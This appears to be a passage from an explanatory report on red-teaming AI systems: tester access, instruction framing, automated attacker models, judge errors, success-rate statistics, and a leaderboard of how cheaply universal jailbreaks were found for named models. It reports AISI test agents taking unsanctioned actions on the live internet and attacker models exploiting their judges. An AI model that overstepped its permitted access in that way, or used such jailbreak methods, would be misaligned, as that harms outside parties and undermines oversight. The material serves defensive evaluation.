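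Twelve models played the assistant, and testers did not know which one they were talking to. There were four kinds of model, each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The first kind had no real safety measures. The second was given sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well. The third used rejection sampling, writing 16 replies and showing the tester the two that the scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies the scoring model rates highly.

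The RLHF models became harder to attack as they got bigger, while the other three kinds showed no such trend. The models using rejection sampling were the most resistant overall, though often because they dodged the question. The sample conversations made little difference, which surprised the researchers because the same technique had worked well in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. This result illustrates how a safeguard can do well on a benchmark even though people can get past it.

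The finding on size is weaker than it looks. It appears in the scoring model's ratings, which the RLHF models had been trained to raise. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four kinds of model. Those ratings were also unreliable. When three other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original tester was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the question to yes or no raised agreement only to 0.49.

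About 50 people in the crowd made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and some of them saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insult for one group of people after another. Ganguli and colleagues checked for differences in the testers' skill and concluded that these could not explain their main results.

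The assistant in the 2022 study could only chat, whereas many current systems can also browse, run programs and make purchases, so a tester may have to record a long series of actions to show what went wrong. OpenAI expects attackers to need more effort as models become more robust, and testers to need more expertise to judge the answers. The study's result on model size is also a poor guide to current products, because it came from one company's models, which were all small by today's standards and lacked the classifiers and account monitoring that now surround many chatbots.

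### Levels of access

OpenAI describes four levels of access that it can give to testers.

| What testers attack | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | First signs of new abilities | Its full abilities, because it is awkward to use |
| Model with some safeguards, such as refusal training | Which refusals fail, and what later training has added | How safe the finished product will be |
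| Unreleased product with model and system safeguards | How well the layers work together | The effect of monitoring and bans, which may not be running yet |
| Released product | How well the whole defence works, bans included | The chance to fix a flaw before users meet it |

Some exercises give testers a helpful-only model, which usually gives a better picture of a system's abilities than an unfinished early model because it lacks only the refusals. The most generous arrangement, which almost no real attacker would have, would give testers this model alongside the protected product, switch off account bans, and let them read the design documents.

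One reason to give testers documents and a helpful-only model is that testers have so little time. Thirty testers working 80 hours each put in 2,400 hours. If 10,000 users spend 15 minutes each on launch day, they put in 2,500. The documents and model let testers skip work that the public will eventually do anyway. They also help testers locate faults. If the helpful-only model gives a useless answer to a dangerous question, the finished product's refusal was not withholding anything useful. Testers also need protection from bans because their job is to send the kind of request that gets people banned.

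Testers' extra access makes their successes harder to interpret. Suppose a tester with no risk of a ban finds a working jailbreak on her 400th attempt, but the live product closes an account after 20 refusals. An attacker would have needed 20 accounts to do the same. At the invented price of $200 per stolen account in the airline example, those would cost $4,000, more than the $3,500 needed to bribe an employee. The tester has found a real flaw, but her result alone does not show that the gang would find it worth using.

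The builder shouldn't take too much comfort from that sum, because attackers don't have to search for jailbreaks on the live product. Fredrikson describes jailbreaks that people found on small, downloadable models and that worked unchanged on the most advanced systems. Someone who practises on a downloaded model doesn't trigger the company's monitoring, and may need only one account for the final attack.

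A failed attack is easier to interpret than a successful one. If skilled people with every advantage can't break the system, that is better evidence of its strength than the same failure by people who saw only the public product. This evidence still covers only the attacks they tried, which depend partly on what the organisers told them to look for.

### What testers are told

OpenAI's instructions to testers can include a description of the model and its existing safeguards, the areas of most concern, and a format for reporting. Testers may explore as they like in an open-ended exercise, while in a more structured one they are given a threat model to follow. OpenAI may provide access through an API, which lets testers' programs send many requests, or through the ordinary product, which shows testers what a user would see. A third kind of interface displays several answers to the same prompt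 side by side. Testers usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is and why.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. They found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Their length ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some asked for any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and divided it into categories. Many never defined harm. Instructions for people typically began with the aim of the exercise and often listed forbidden actions, whereas those for AI attackers tended to assign a role and often said the attacker had no ethical limits.

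The researchers then ran an experiment that varied the instructions while keeping the attacker the same. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, including the one that Ganguli and colleagues had used. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in all. For bodily harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest named a particular poison.

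The same language model then played the attacker, and no human testers took part. The model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically, and the researchers tried all of them on five target models. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored every answer out of ten and counted six or more as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate (share of attacks) |
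|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / as one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with worked examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with a definition of the harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

Examples may help because they give the attacker a pattern to copy. But a definition, Feffer and colleagues suggest, sets a boundary and may trigger refusals. Medium-length instructions did worst, perhaps because they restricted the attacker without giving it much useful information. These explanations are guesses, as the experiment did not test them.

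For two of the three kinds of harm, success fell at each step as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. That rise alone accounts for the overall pattern, in which vague and exact instructions both succeeded more often than those in between. On some well-defended models, naming a severe physical harm outright led to firm refusals that a broader request had avoided.

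The researchers also found that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. If one company's testers look for psychological harm and another's for physical harm, a difference in their success rates may be due more to the instructions than to the models. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate published without its instructions cannot be interpreted. They recommend that companies at least describe the instructions if the full text would be dangerous to release.

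The evidence is stronger for the effects of harm type and level of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately, than for the effects of examples and definitions. The examples and definitions were already part of the five original texts, so those two comparisons rest on five documents, regardless of how many attacks were generated from them, and other differences between the documents could explain the results. The same patterns appeared when the experiment was repeated with a more advanced model as both attacker and target. We don't know whether people would react the same way. If definitions lowered the success rate by making the attacking model less likely to comply, they might not affect human testers at all.

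A success rate is also an incomplete measure of an exercise. Instructions that lead testers to fifty versions of one known trick will score better than instructions that lead them to a single new kind of failure, even though the new failure may be more useful to the builder. The airline could give half its testers an open brief and the other half the threat model, then compare what they find.

### Deciding when to stop

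Some of the exercises in the review by Feffer and colleagues gave testers a fixed time, from thirty minutes to two weeks. Others stopped after a fixed number of requests, or once the results levelled off. A fixed limit is easy to plan and allows a clear statement afterwards, such as "nobody obtained a false refund within forty hours". Results can level off because the testers have run out of ideas, so waiting for that point may be less thorough than it sounds. A new tester who found four more flaws on her first day would show that this had happened.

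If two teams work separately, organisers can estimate how many flaws both have missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws in the airline's chatbot, the second finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate also doesn't show how serious the remaining flaws are.

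### Rules of engagement and containment

A test can harm people who never agreed to take part. If a tester gets the airline's chatbot to release a real passenger's itinerary, the passenger has lost her privacy even though the tester meant well. Organisers therefore write rules of engagement covering what testers may and may not attack. The airline would supply invented passengers, bookings for flights that don't exist, and payment software with no connection to a bank. It would tell testers who came across a real person's data to stop and report it immediately.

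The rules should also cover what testers learn. OpenAI notes that a new jailbreak can help criminals if it leaks before the flaw is fixed, so it recommends strict access controls and careful disclosure. It also worries that early access to a model gives testers with their own research or business interests an unfair advantage.

Human testers can read such rules and have something to lose by breaking them, but an AI agent under test may do things that its operators never thought to forbid. Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that models had reached real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July, AISI counted 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live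 internet, according to figures from the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The agents' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knew of no harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that most of the behaviour came from an agent that ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

AISI wanted to know the most that the models could do, so it had switched off some of their safety filters. It had also given them open internet access, because a real attacker would have it. Out-Law, a legal news service, adds that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they must not do online. AISI had sensible reasons for the first two choices, but together with the lack of instructions, they left very little to stop a model that was trying hard to finish its task from reaching somebody else's computer.

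These were capability tests run with the guardrails off, and CyberScoop notes that the other recent escapes happened under the same condition. The escapes are therefore not evidence that an outsider can get past the safeguards on the public versions of these models, but they do show that a test needs its own threat model, which includes the system under test as a possible attacker.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, after it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests while they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. Written prohibitions are worth having, but an agent may ignore or misread them, while a network that refuses connections by default does not rely on the agent to obey. This makes tests somewhat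 less realistic, since a sealed-off agent lacks tools that an attacker would use.

### Disturbing material and missing testers

Red-teamers repeatedly try to make AI systems produce disturbing material. OpenAI warns that this work can cause psychological harm, especially to members of groups that the material targets, and recommends fair pay, informed consent and access to mental-health support.

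Ganguli and colleagues consulted people who had managed content moderators, who review abusive posts for social-media companies. On their advice, the researchers described the unpleasant material to testers in advance, encouraged breaks, and told them to choose only topics they could tolerate. The researchers took more care with those who reviewed other testers' conversations, because reviewers had not chosen the subjects. Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour with no quota, could preview a conversation and skip it, and shared a chat channel with the researchers.

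Fifteen reviewers returned 49 survey forms. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and several wrote that they enjoyed the work. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the survey was optional and people who found the task distressing may have been the least likely to stay and fill it in. Automation does not remove the need to read distressing material. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked their machines' output.

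Letting testers avoid subjects that upset them is right, but it can leave those subjects poorly tested. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common topics in the sample of attacks that Anthropic's reviewers labelled. That may be partly because testers were free to avoid them, though the study cannot show this. An organiser who needs these subjects tested can recruit people who already deal with them professionally, and give those testers more support.

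Other gaps came from who took part. Of the 324 crowdworkers, 115 answered a demographic survey. Nobody in that group was under 25, one person identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish, and about two thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of Americans. None of the nearly 39,000 attacks asked for harmful code, even though the models had been trained on code and could write some. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got abusive text from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. Some crowdworkers asked for help with bombs or illegal drugs, but the researchers could not tell whether those people knew enough chemistry to judge the replies.

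A larger crowd of the same kind would probably have left many of the same gaps. The airline might do better to check whether someone on the red team understands each attacker on its list. Its engineers can easily imagine the prankster. For the man looking for his former partner, the airline would do well to hire somebody who has worked with victims of stalking and knows what such men already have and what they say on the phone. A builder with users in forty countries would need many more such people, and OpenAI concedes that organisations with less money may be unable to test this way on a large scale.

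## Automating the search for weaknesses

A builder who can't hire enough testers can have a language model write the attacks. An attacker model proposes an attack, the target (the system under test) answers it, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the answer. The score guides the next proposal. In outline:

```
history = empty
repeat until the budget runs out:
    attack = attacker proposes, given the goal and the history
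    answer = target responds to the attack
    score  = judge rates how far the answer meets the goal
    add attack, answer and score to the history
pass the highest-scoring attempts to a person
```

For the airline, the goal might be a refund that the rules don't allow. Programs differ mainly in how they use the score. Some show the attacker model its best earlier attempts as examples. Others have it read the target's refusal and revise the attack, perhaps trying several revisions at once and dropping the weakest. A third method, reinforcement learning, changes the attacker model itself, making it more likely to write whatever scored well.

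Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that removing a model's refusal training does not automatically make it a good attacker. They concluded that a builder has to train the attacker on the target's weaknesses.

### Half a million questions

The idea goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which tested a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot's underlying model also generated the attacks, and a much smaller model, trained to recognise offensive replies, classified the chatbot's responses.

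The researchers first prompted the attacker for a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million different questions. The judge marked 3.7 per cent of the chatbot's replies as offensive, 18,444 in all. To raise that rate, the researchers gave the attacker examples of questions that had worked, then trained it on such questions, and finally used reinforcement learning. The last method drew an offensive reply more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled into repeating one kind of question that worked.

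The large number of questions also exposed faults that could be identified without relying on anyone's opinion. The researchers used text matching to find 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the chatbot's training data. Another 100,000 questions, written to ask for phone numbers, produced 3,206 replies that contained one. In one reply, the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own.

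Generated tests have since become common. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a shift from hand-written prompts to programs that produce large numbers of tests for a particular domain. One such program, ASTRAL, found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test sets. The review, by staff of the IT company Infosys, is more useful for learning what methods exist than for judging how well they work. Its search also returned datasets for training image classifiers, which it discusses at length while acknowledging that they have no direct connection with red-teaming.

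### Why the attacks converge

The attacker keeps returning to "invisible" because of how reinforcement learning scores its attacks. Suppose it writes 16 attacks on one goal and four succeed. A common method, group-relative policy optimisation, gives each success a 1 and each failure a 0, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The average here is 0.25, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce the text of the successes and less likely to produce the text of the failures.

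This calculation treats the four successes the same whether they used four different ideas or one. It also penalises a promising new idea that narrowly failed as heavily as a hopeless one. Each new batch contains more of whatever worked in the last, so the same ideas supply more and more of the successes. Luck can set the direction early, because a single success among 16 attacks scores nearly +4.

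*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing in three training runs. A program converted each attack into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated how far apart the attacks on each goal were. After 24 updates to the attacker, the attacks were 61 to 63 per cent as spread out as at the start. Over the same period, the typical success rate rose from about 4 to 40 per cent, so anyone watching only that figure would have thought the search was going well.

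The target was also being trained during those runs, and might have caused the narrowing by learning to refuse all but a few attacks. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested this by leaving the target unchanged in one run. After 12 updates, the attacks in that run had narrowed to 50 per cent of their original spread, compared with 89 per cent when the target was learning. After 24 updates the figures were 52 and 55 per cent, so training the target had delayed the narrowing but not prevented it.

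Late in the run in which the target was learning, between 83 and 88 per cent of attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the others 52 per cent, so the attacker had largely stopped producing attacks that worked almost as well. A builder who saw only the late attacks might block that opening and leave the other weaknesses in place.

Tava ran each version of the follow-up only once, and no person checked the judge's verdicts, so the exact figures are uncertain. The narrowing is better established because it also appeared in the three earlier runs and in the work of Perez and of Bullwinkel, Kim and their colleagues.

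### Rewarding variety

The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. Perez and colleagues penalised it for drifting too far from the way it originally wrote. With a stronger penalty, the attacker succeeded less often, but its questions were about as varied and as hard for the chatbot as those written by paid human adversaries. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues tried two newer techniques for preserving variety, and neither solved the problem.

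*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports mixed results from adding a diversity term to training. In one comparison, the attacker did slightly worse on the kinds of goal it had trained on but better on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks varied more. With some other settings, adding the term made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

If a reward for variety depends on wording, an attacker can also earn it by phrasing one idea in many ways. *PIPETTE* (2026), a system for finding prompt injections, therefore keeps a record of the strategies it has found and rewards attacks that the record does not cover. The record has to grow during the search, because otherwise the attacker could find one new strategy and collect the reward for it indefinitely.

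Another approach is to specify in advance how the attacks should vary. The existing program RainbowPlus rewrites a starting set of harmful requests using combinations of risk category and attack style. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added a description of the person supposedly making the request, so the attacker model has to supply that person's tone, motives and circumstances.

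The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, wrote four personas themselves, two of them experts in manipulation and two ordinary users. They also had a program invent personas to suit each request. It asked a model to rate how well the current persona and a new one fitted the request, and kept the better one. They started from up to 150 harmful requests and attacked six models. These are the averages:

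| Persona | Attack success rate (share of attempts) | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Using a single expert persona raised the success rate but made the attacks less varied. Inventing a new expert persona for each request improved both success rate and variety, and invented ordinary users gave the most variety. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive helps an attack succeed and that details of everyday life add variety. That is plausible, but their experts and ordinary users differed in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the causes.

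The diversity score is the weaker of the two results. It measures how many words the attacks share, and a yoga instructor uses different words from a political strategist. In Tava's follow-up, a measure based on shared three-word phrases hardly changed while the attacks were converging in meaning. The personas varied the vocabulary, but they may not have introduced as many new ideas. The success rates depend on GPT-4o, which rewrote the requests, judged the answers and was one of the six targets.

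### When the judge is wrong

A small error rate in the judge can produce a large error in the results, because real successes are usually rare. Suppose the airline's program makes 10,000 attempts and 50 truly succeed. The judge catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real failures | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
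| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The judge labels 244 attempts as successes, but only 45 of them are. It classifies 98 per cent of the attempts correctly, yet it makes the attack success rate look nearly five times as high as it is. If the airline then fixed every flaw, the judge would still label 200 of the next 10,000 attempts as successes, and the fixes would seem to have achieved very little.

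Repeated attempts make this worse, because many studies count a goal as achieved if the judge marks any attempt at it as successful. With the same 2 per cent error, a hundred failed attempts at one goal have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a method can look effective just because it makes many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked lowest after a correction for the judge's false alarms.

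Judges also give conflicting results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding on 24 per cent of goals with Claude Haiku and 40 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the order reversed, with 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for 3.5 Sonnet. A builder's choice between the two models on this evidence would have depended on which judge was used.

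Because the judge's score guides the search, the attacker also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues describe a common failure in which the attacker itself answered the harmful request instead of attacking the target. They gave such attempts a score of zero, and did the same when a target being trained answered English requests largely in a non-Latin script, which would have been an easy way to confuse the judge.

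Where possible, the best remedy is to check what happened instead of relying on a model's judgment. The airline can check its payment records to see whether the chatbot issued a refund. There is no such check for abusive text or dangerous advice, so someone has to read the flagged answers. At three minutes each, reading the 244 flagged answers takes about 12 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000.

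A second judge can shorten that list. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, both would flag about 40 of the real successes and only four of the failures. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, so the improvement is likely to be smaller. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

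The five missed successes are harder to find. A random sample of 500 unflagged answers would probably contain none of them, so testing the judge on answers that people have already classified is better. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which the judge flags an answer, which catches more successes but gives people more answers to read.

A builder who knows the judge's error rates can also correct the total. In the example, the judge would produce about 200 of the 244 flags even if every attempt had failed. But when successes are rare, a small error in the estimated rates can greatly change the corrected total. If the judge actually flagged 2.4 per cent of failures, the same 244 flags would imply about five real successes instead of 50.

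### Agents that run whole campaigns

A person still has to choose the attack methods, write code to connect them to the target, and sort the results. Some companies now offer agents that do this work too. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one from Dreadnode, a security company. All three authors work there, so they have a commercial interest in how well it performs.

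The user tells the agent in ordinary English what to test. The agent picks from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of rewriting a request and 130 scoring tools. It writes and runs the necessary programs, then produces a report that ranks the findings by severity. The user can ask for another method without explaining the task again.

In the case study, the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout model with 68 harmful goals. It completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 attempts, in about three hours. The user wrote no code. The reported attack success rate was 85 per cent.

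The detailed results don't support that headline figure of 85 per cent, which is 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. The same table lists only 401 attacks (59.5 per cent) as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. The other 253 were refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must have come from attacks that the target refused. The table also lists exactly 152 findings as low severity. Even the 59.5 per cent figure relies on an automated judge, which was the same model that had written the attacks. Dreadnode's software lets people overrule the judge and then recalculates the totals, but the case study doesn't report how often anyone did so.

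In their subtitle, Dheekonda and colleagues promise a reduction "from weeks to hours", but nobody timed experts on the same task. They acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of methods with an expert's. Automating the set-up probably saves a good deal of time, but checking the results also takes time. A three-hour run produced 573 findings, which would take a person almost 29 hours to read at three minutes each.

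### What programs and people each find

The best early evidence comes from Perez and colleagues, who compared their program's questions with ones that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier study. About 36 per cent of the human questions were offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of the program's first half-million and at most 19 per cent of those produced by reinforcement learning. The people had mostly tried to provoke the chatbot, while the program often found innocent questions that got an offensive reply. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human data. Some of that difference may arise because the human set contained only 2,598 opening questions.

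Automated attacks seem to succeed more often than manual ones on tasks with a set goal. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-written by two of them, in which 1,674 people attempted 30 challenges that involved attacking language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. If the participants chose their own approach, some of the gap may be because people who know how to automate an attack are more skilled.

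These programs search for harms that the judge can detect, usually starting from a list of known ones. They are good at finding new routes to those harms, but they earn no reward for finding a kind of harm that the judge can't detect, however serious it is. Perez and colleagues went some way beyond a fixed list by having their program generate 10,000 names of groups that the chatbot might insult. The names included "Gnomes" and "people who like brunch", and the researchers recommended that people review the results of such searches.

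People don't automatically supply the missing variety. Some of the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 experiment also reused templates. Deng and colleagues had 11 professionals attack a model unaided, then with the categories that RainbowPlus uses, and then with a program that used personas they wrote themselves. All 11 said the persona program suggested attacks they wouldn't have thought of. Participants who edited the program's suggestions more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With so few people and a fixed order of tasks, these results are only weak evidence that a person and a program work better together than either does alone. One participant said most of the generated requests sounded like an outsider describing a group, not a member of it.

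Srivastava and colleagues also favour combining automation with human oversight. The airline could run its program every night against a list of goals and keep the attacks that work as regression tests for later versions of the chatbot. Its adviser on stalking could add the goal of the man looking for his former partner, and check whether the program imitates him convincingly.

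## Measuring resistance to attack

Suppose the airline's testers send 10,000 requests to the refund chatbot over 50 hours, and 100 of those requests get a refund that the rules don't allow. The first success comes after six hours. Most of the later ones reuse its wording with small changes. The engineers trace all 100 to only four flaws.

The airline could report this result in several ways. One is the attack success rate, which is 1 per cent of attempts. This rate is good for comparing two versions of the chatbot under identical attacks, but it mixes how hard it is to find a flaw with how easy it is to reuse.

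Counting discoveries avoids this problem. The testers made 0.4 discoveries per thousand queries, a figure that should fall as the airline repairs the easier flaws. But someone has to decide when two successes exploit the same flaw, and a trivial flaw counts as much as a disastrous one. The time to the first success is closer to what an attacker cares about, and the airline's forty-hour requirement depends on it. But luck affects this figure the most, since another team might have needed one hour or thirty.

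### Success within many attempts

Attackers rarely stop after one try, so a builder also needs the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With *p* at 1 per cent and *k* at 100, this comes to 63 per cent.

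The same reasoning gives the expected cost of an attack. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt needs 100 attempts on average. If each attempt costs the gang $7 in wages, finding a wording that works costs $700 on average, which is what the airline guessed for its attack tree. Half of such gangs would spend less than $490, because the chance of having succeeded passes 50 per cent at the 69th attempt.

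All this assumes that every goal is equally hard to achieve. Suppose instead that half of the testers' goals have a success rate of 2 per cent per attempt and the other half can't be achieved at all. The average is still 1 per cent. But after 100 attempts at each goal, the testers will have achieved 87 per cent of the first half and none of the second, or 43 per cent overall. After a thousand attempts at each, they would have achieved only 50 per cent, whereas on a system where every goal had a 1 per cent success rate, they would have achieved practically all of them. A builder can tell these two systems apart only by making repeated attempts at each goal and recording the results for each separately.

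Published success rates are hard to compare for similar reasons. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* points out that research groups differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success, which can shift the result for an identical attack by 50 percentage points or more. In its example, an attack that works on 1 per cent of attempts has a success rate of 98 per cent if researchers try it 392 times on each target and count one success as enough.

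### When every attack fails

Suppose the airline repairs the four flaws, and the next 300 attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the probability of 300 straight failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, and a higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The airline can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Three thousand failures would lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, but it never reaches zero, however many attempts fail.

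The rule requires independent attempts, and 300 rewordings of one bad idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. It also applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled. If all 300 attempts were stories told to the chatbot in English, the airline has learned nothing about instructions hidden in an uploaded letter.

### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, measured how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak for each of four companies' flagship models (Timm, Struppek et al., *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

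The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. Some can be used alone to make a harmful request, while others disguise the request, add false authority or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

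Trying every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have taken too many resources, so the researchers eliminated the weak ones in stages. An attack first had to succeed on four of eight requests in an area, then on half of 24 new ones. The researchers tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests for that area, and each had to succeed on 54. A language model judged whether each answer complied, whether it was relevant and how much harmful detail it contained, and an answer had to pass on all three to count as a success.

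| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

About 6 per cent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. The expert mostly did better in areas where the random attacks had already done well, so Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made the attacks more effective but did not uncover new kinds of weakness. That is not very surprising, since both sets of attacks came from the same 67 techniques.

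The two strong systems seem to rely on different layers of defence. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without disguise, Claude Fable 5's service blocked every one before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked most of the biological and cyber requests but at most a fifth of those in any other area, leaving the model to refuse the rest.

### What the dollar figures mean

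The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one, but must check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests candidates one by one, drops the poor ones after eight requests, and stops at the first that passes a longer test. Outside biology, this cost was $102 to $206 per area for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giving every candidate the longer test would cost several times more.

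The models ranked in the same order under all the assumptions the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices. The prices also all assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

The $14,200 was calculated differently, using the rule of three. The researchers took the highest rate of universal jailbreaks still compatible with finding none, and calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The same figure appears wherever the search found nothing, including biology for the two weaker models, so it mostly reflects the size of the test. If the researchers had run ten times as many attacks and still found nothing, the figure would have been about ten times higher for the same safeguards. The formula also gives an average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend far less, although the researchers describe the figure as a minimum.

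By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks is still compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million possible combinations. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less plausible but don't rule it out. The biology results are less certain than the others, because the automated judge missed a third of the successes that people had identified there.

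### A minimum standard, and attackers who change provider

Timm and colleagues turned their test into a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards". A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers call it a minimum because other companies already use the defences it requires and have described them publicly.

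Meeting the standard proves much less. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The researchers left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which cost more to run but can work especially well against the strongest systems. They also tested only five areas of misuse.

The comparison matters most if attackers can switch providers. In an attack tree, the four models would sit under an "or" node, so even if Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break, an attacker could still break Grok 4.5 for about $58. Anthropic would have kept its own model from being misused, which is worth doing, but might not have prevented the harm.

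This argument is weaker if the models differ in what they can do. A jailbroken model cannot replace one that gives correct instructions if its own are wrong, and Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. The relevant price is that of the cheapest model good enough for the attacker's purpose. It could be lower than $58, since the test left out downloadable models, which lack the outer layers of defence.

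An attacker who tries several companies may also be harder to detect. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that security staff might notice repeated attempts, but each company sees only the attempts on its own service. Attackers' ability to try several providers therefore strengthens the case for a standard that every provider has to meet, and FAR.AI proposes that governments require one when they buy AI systems.

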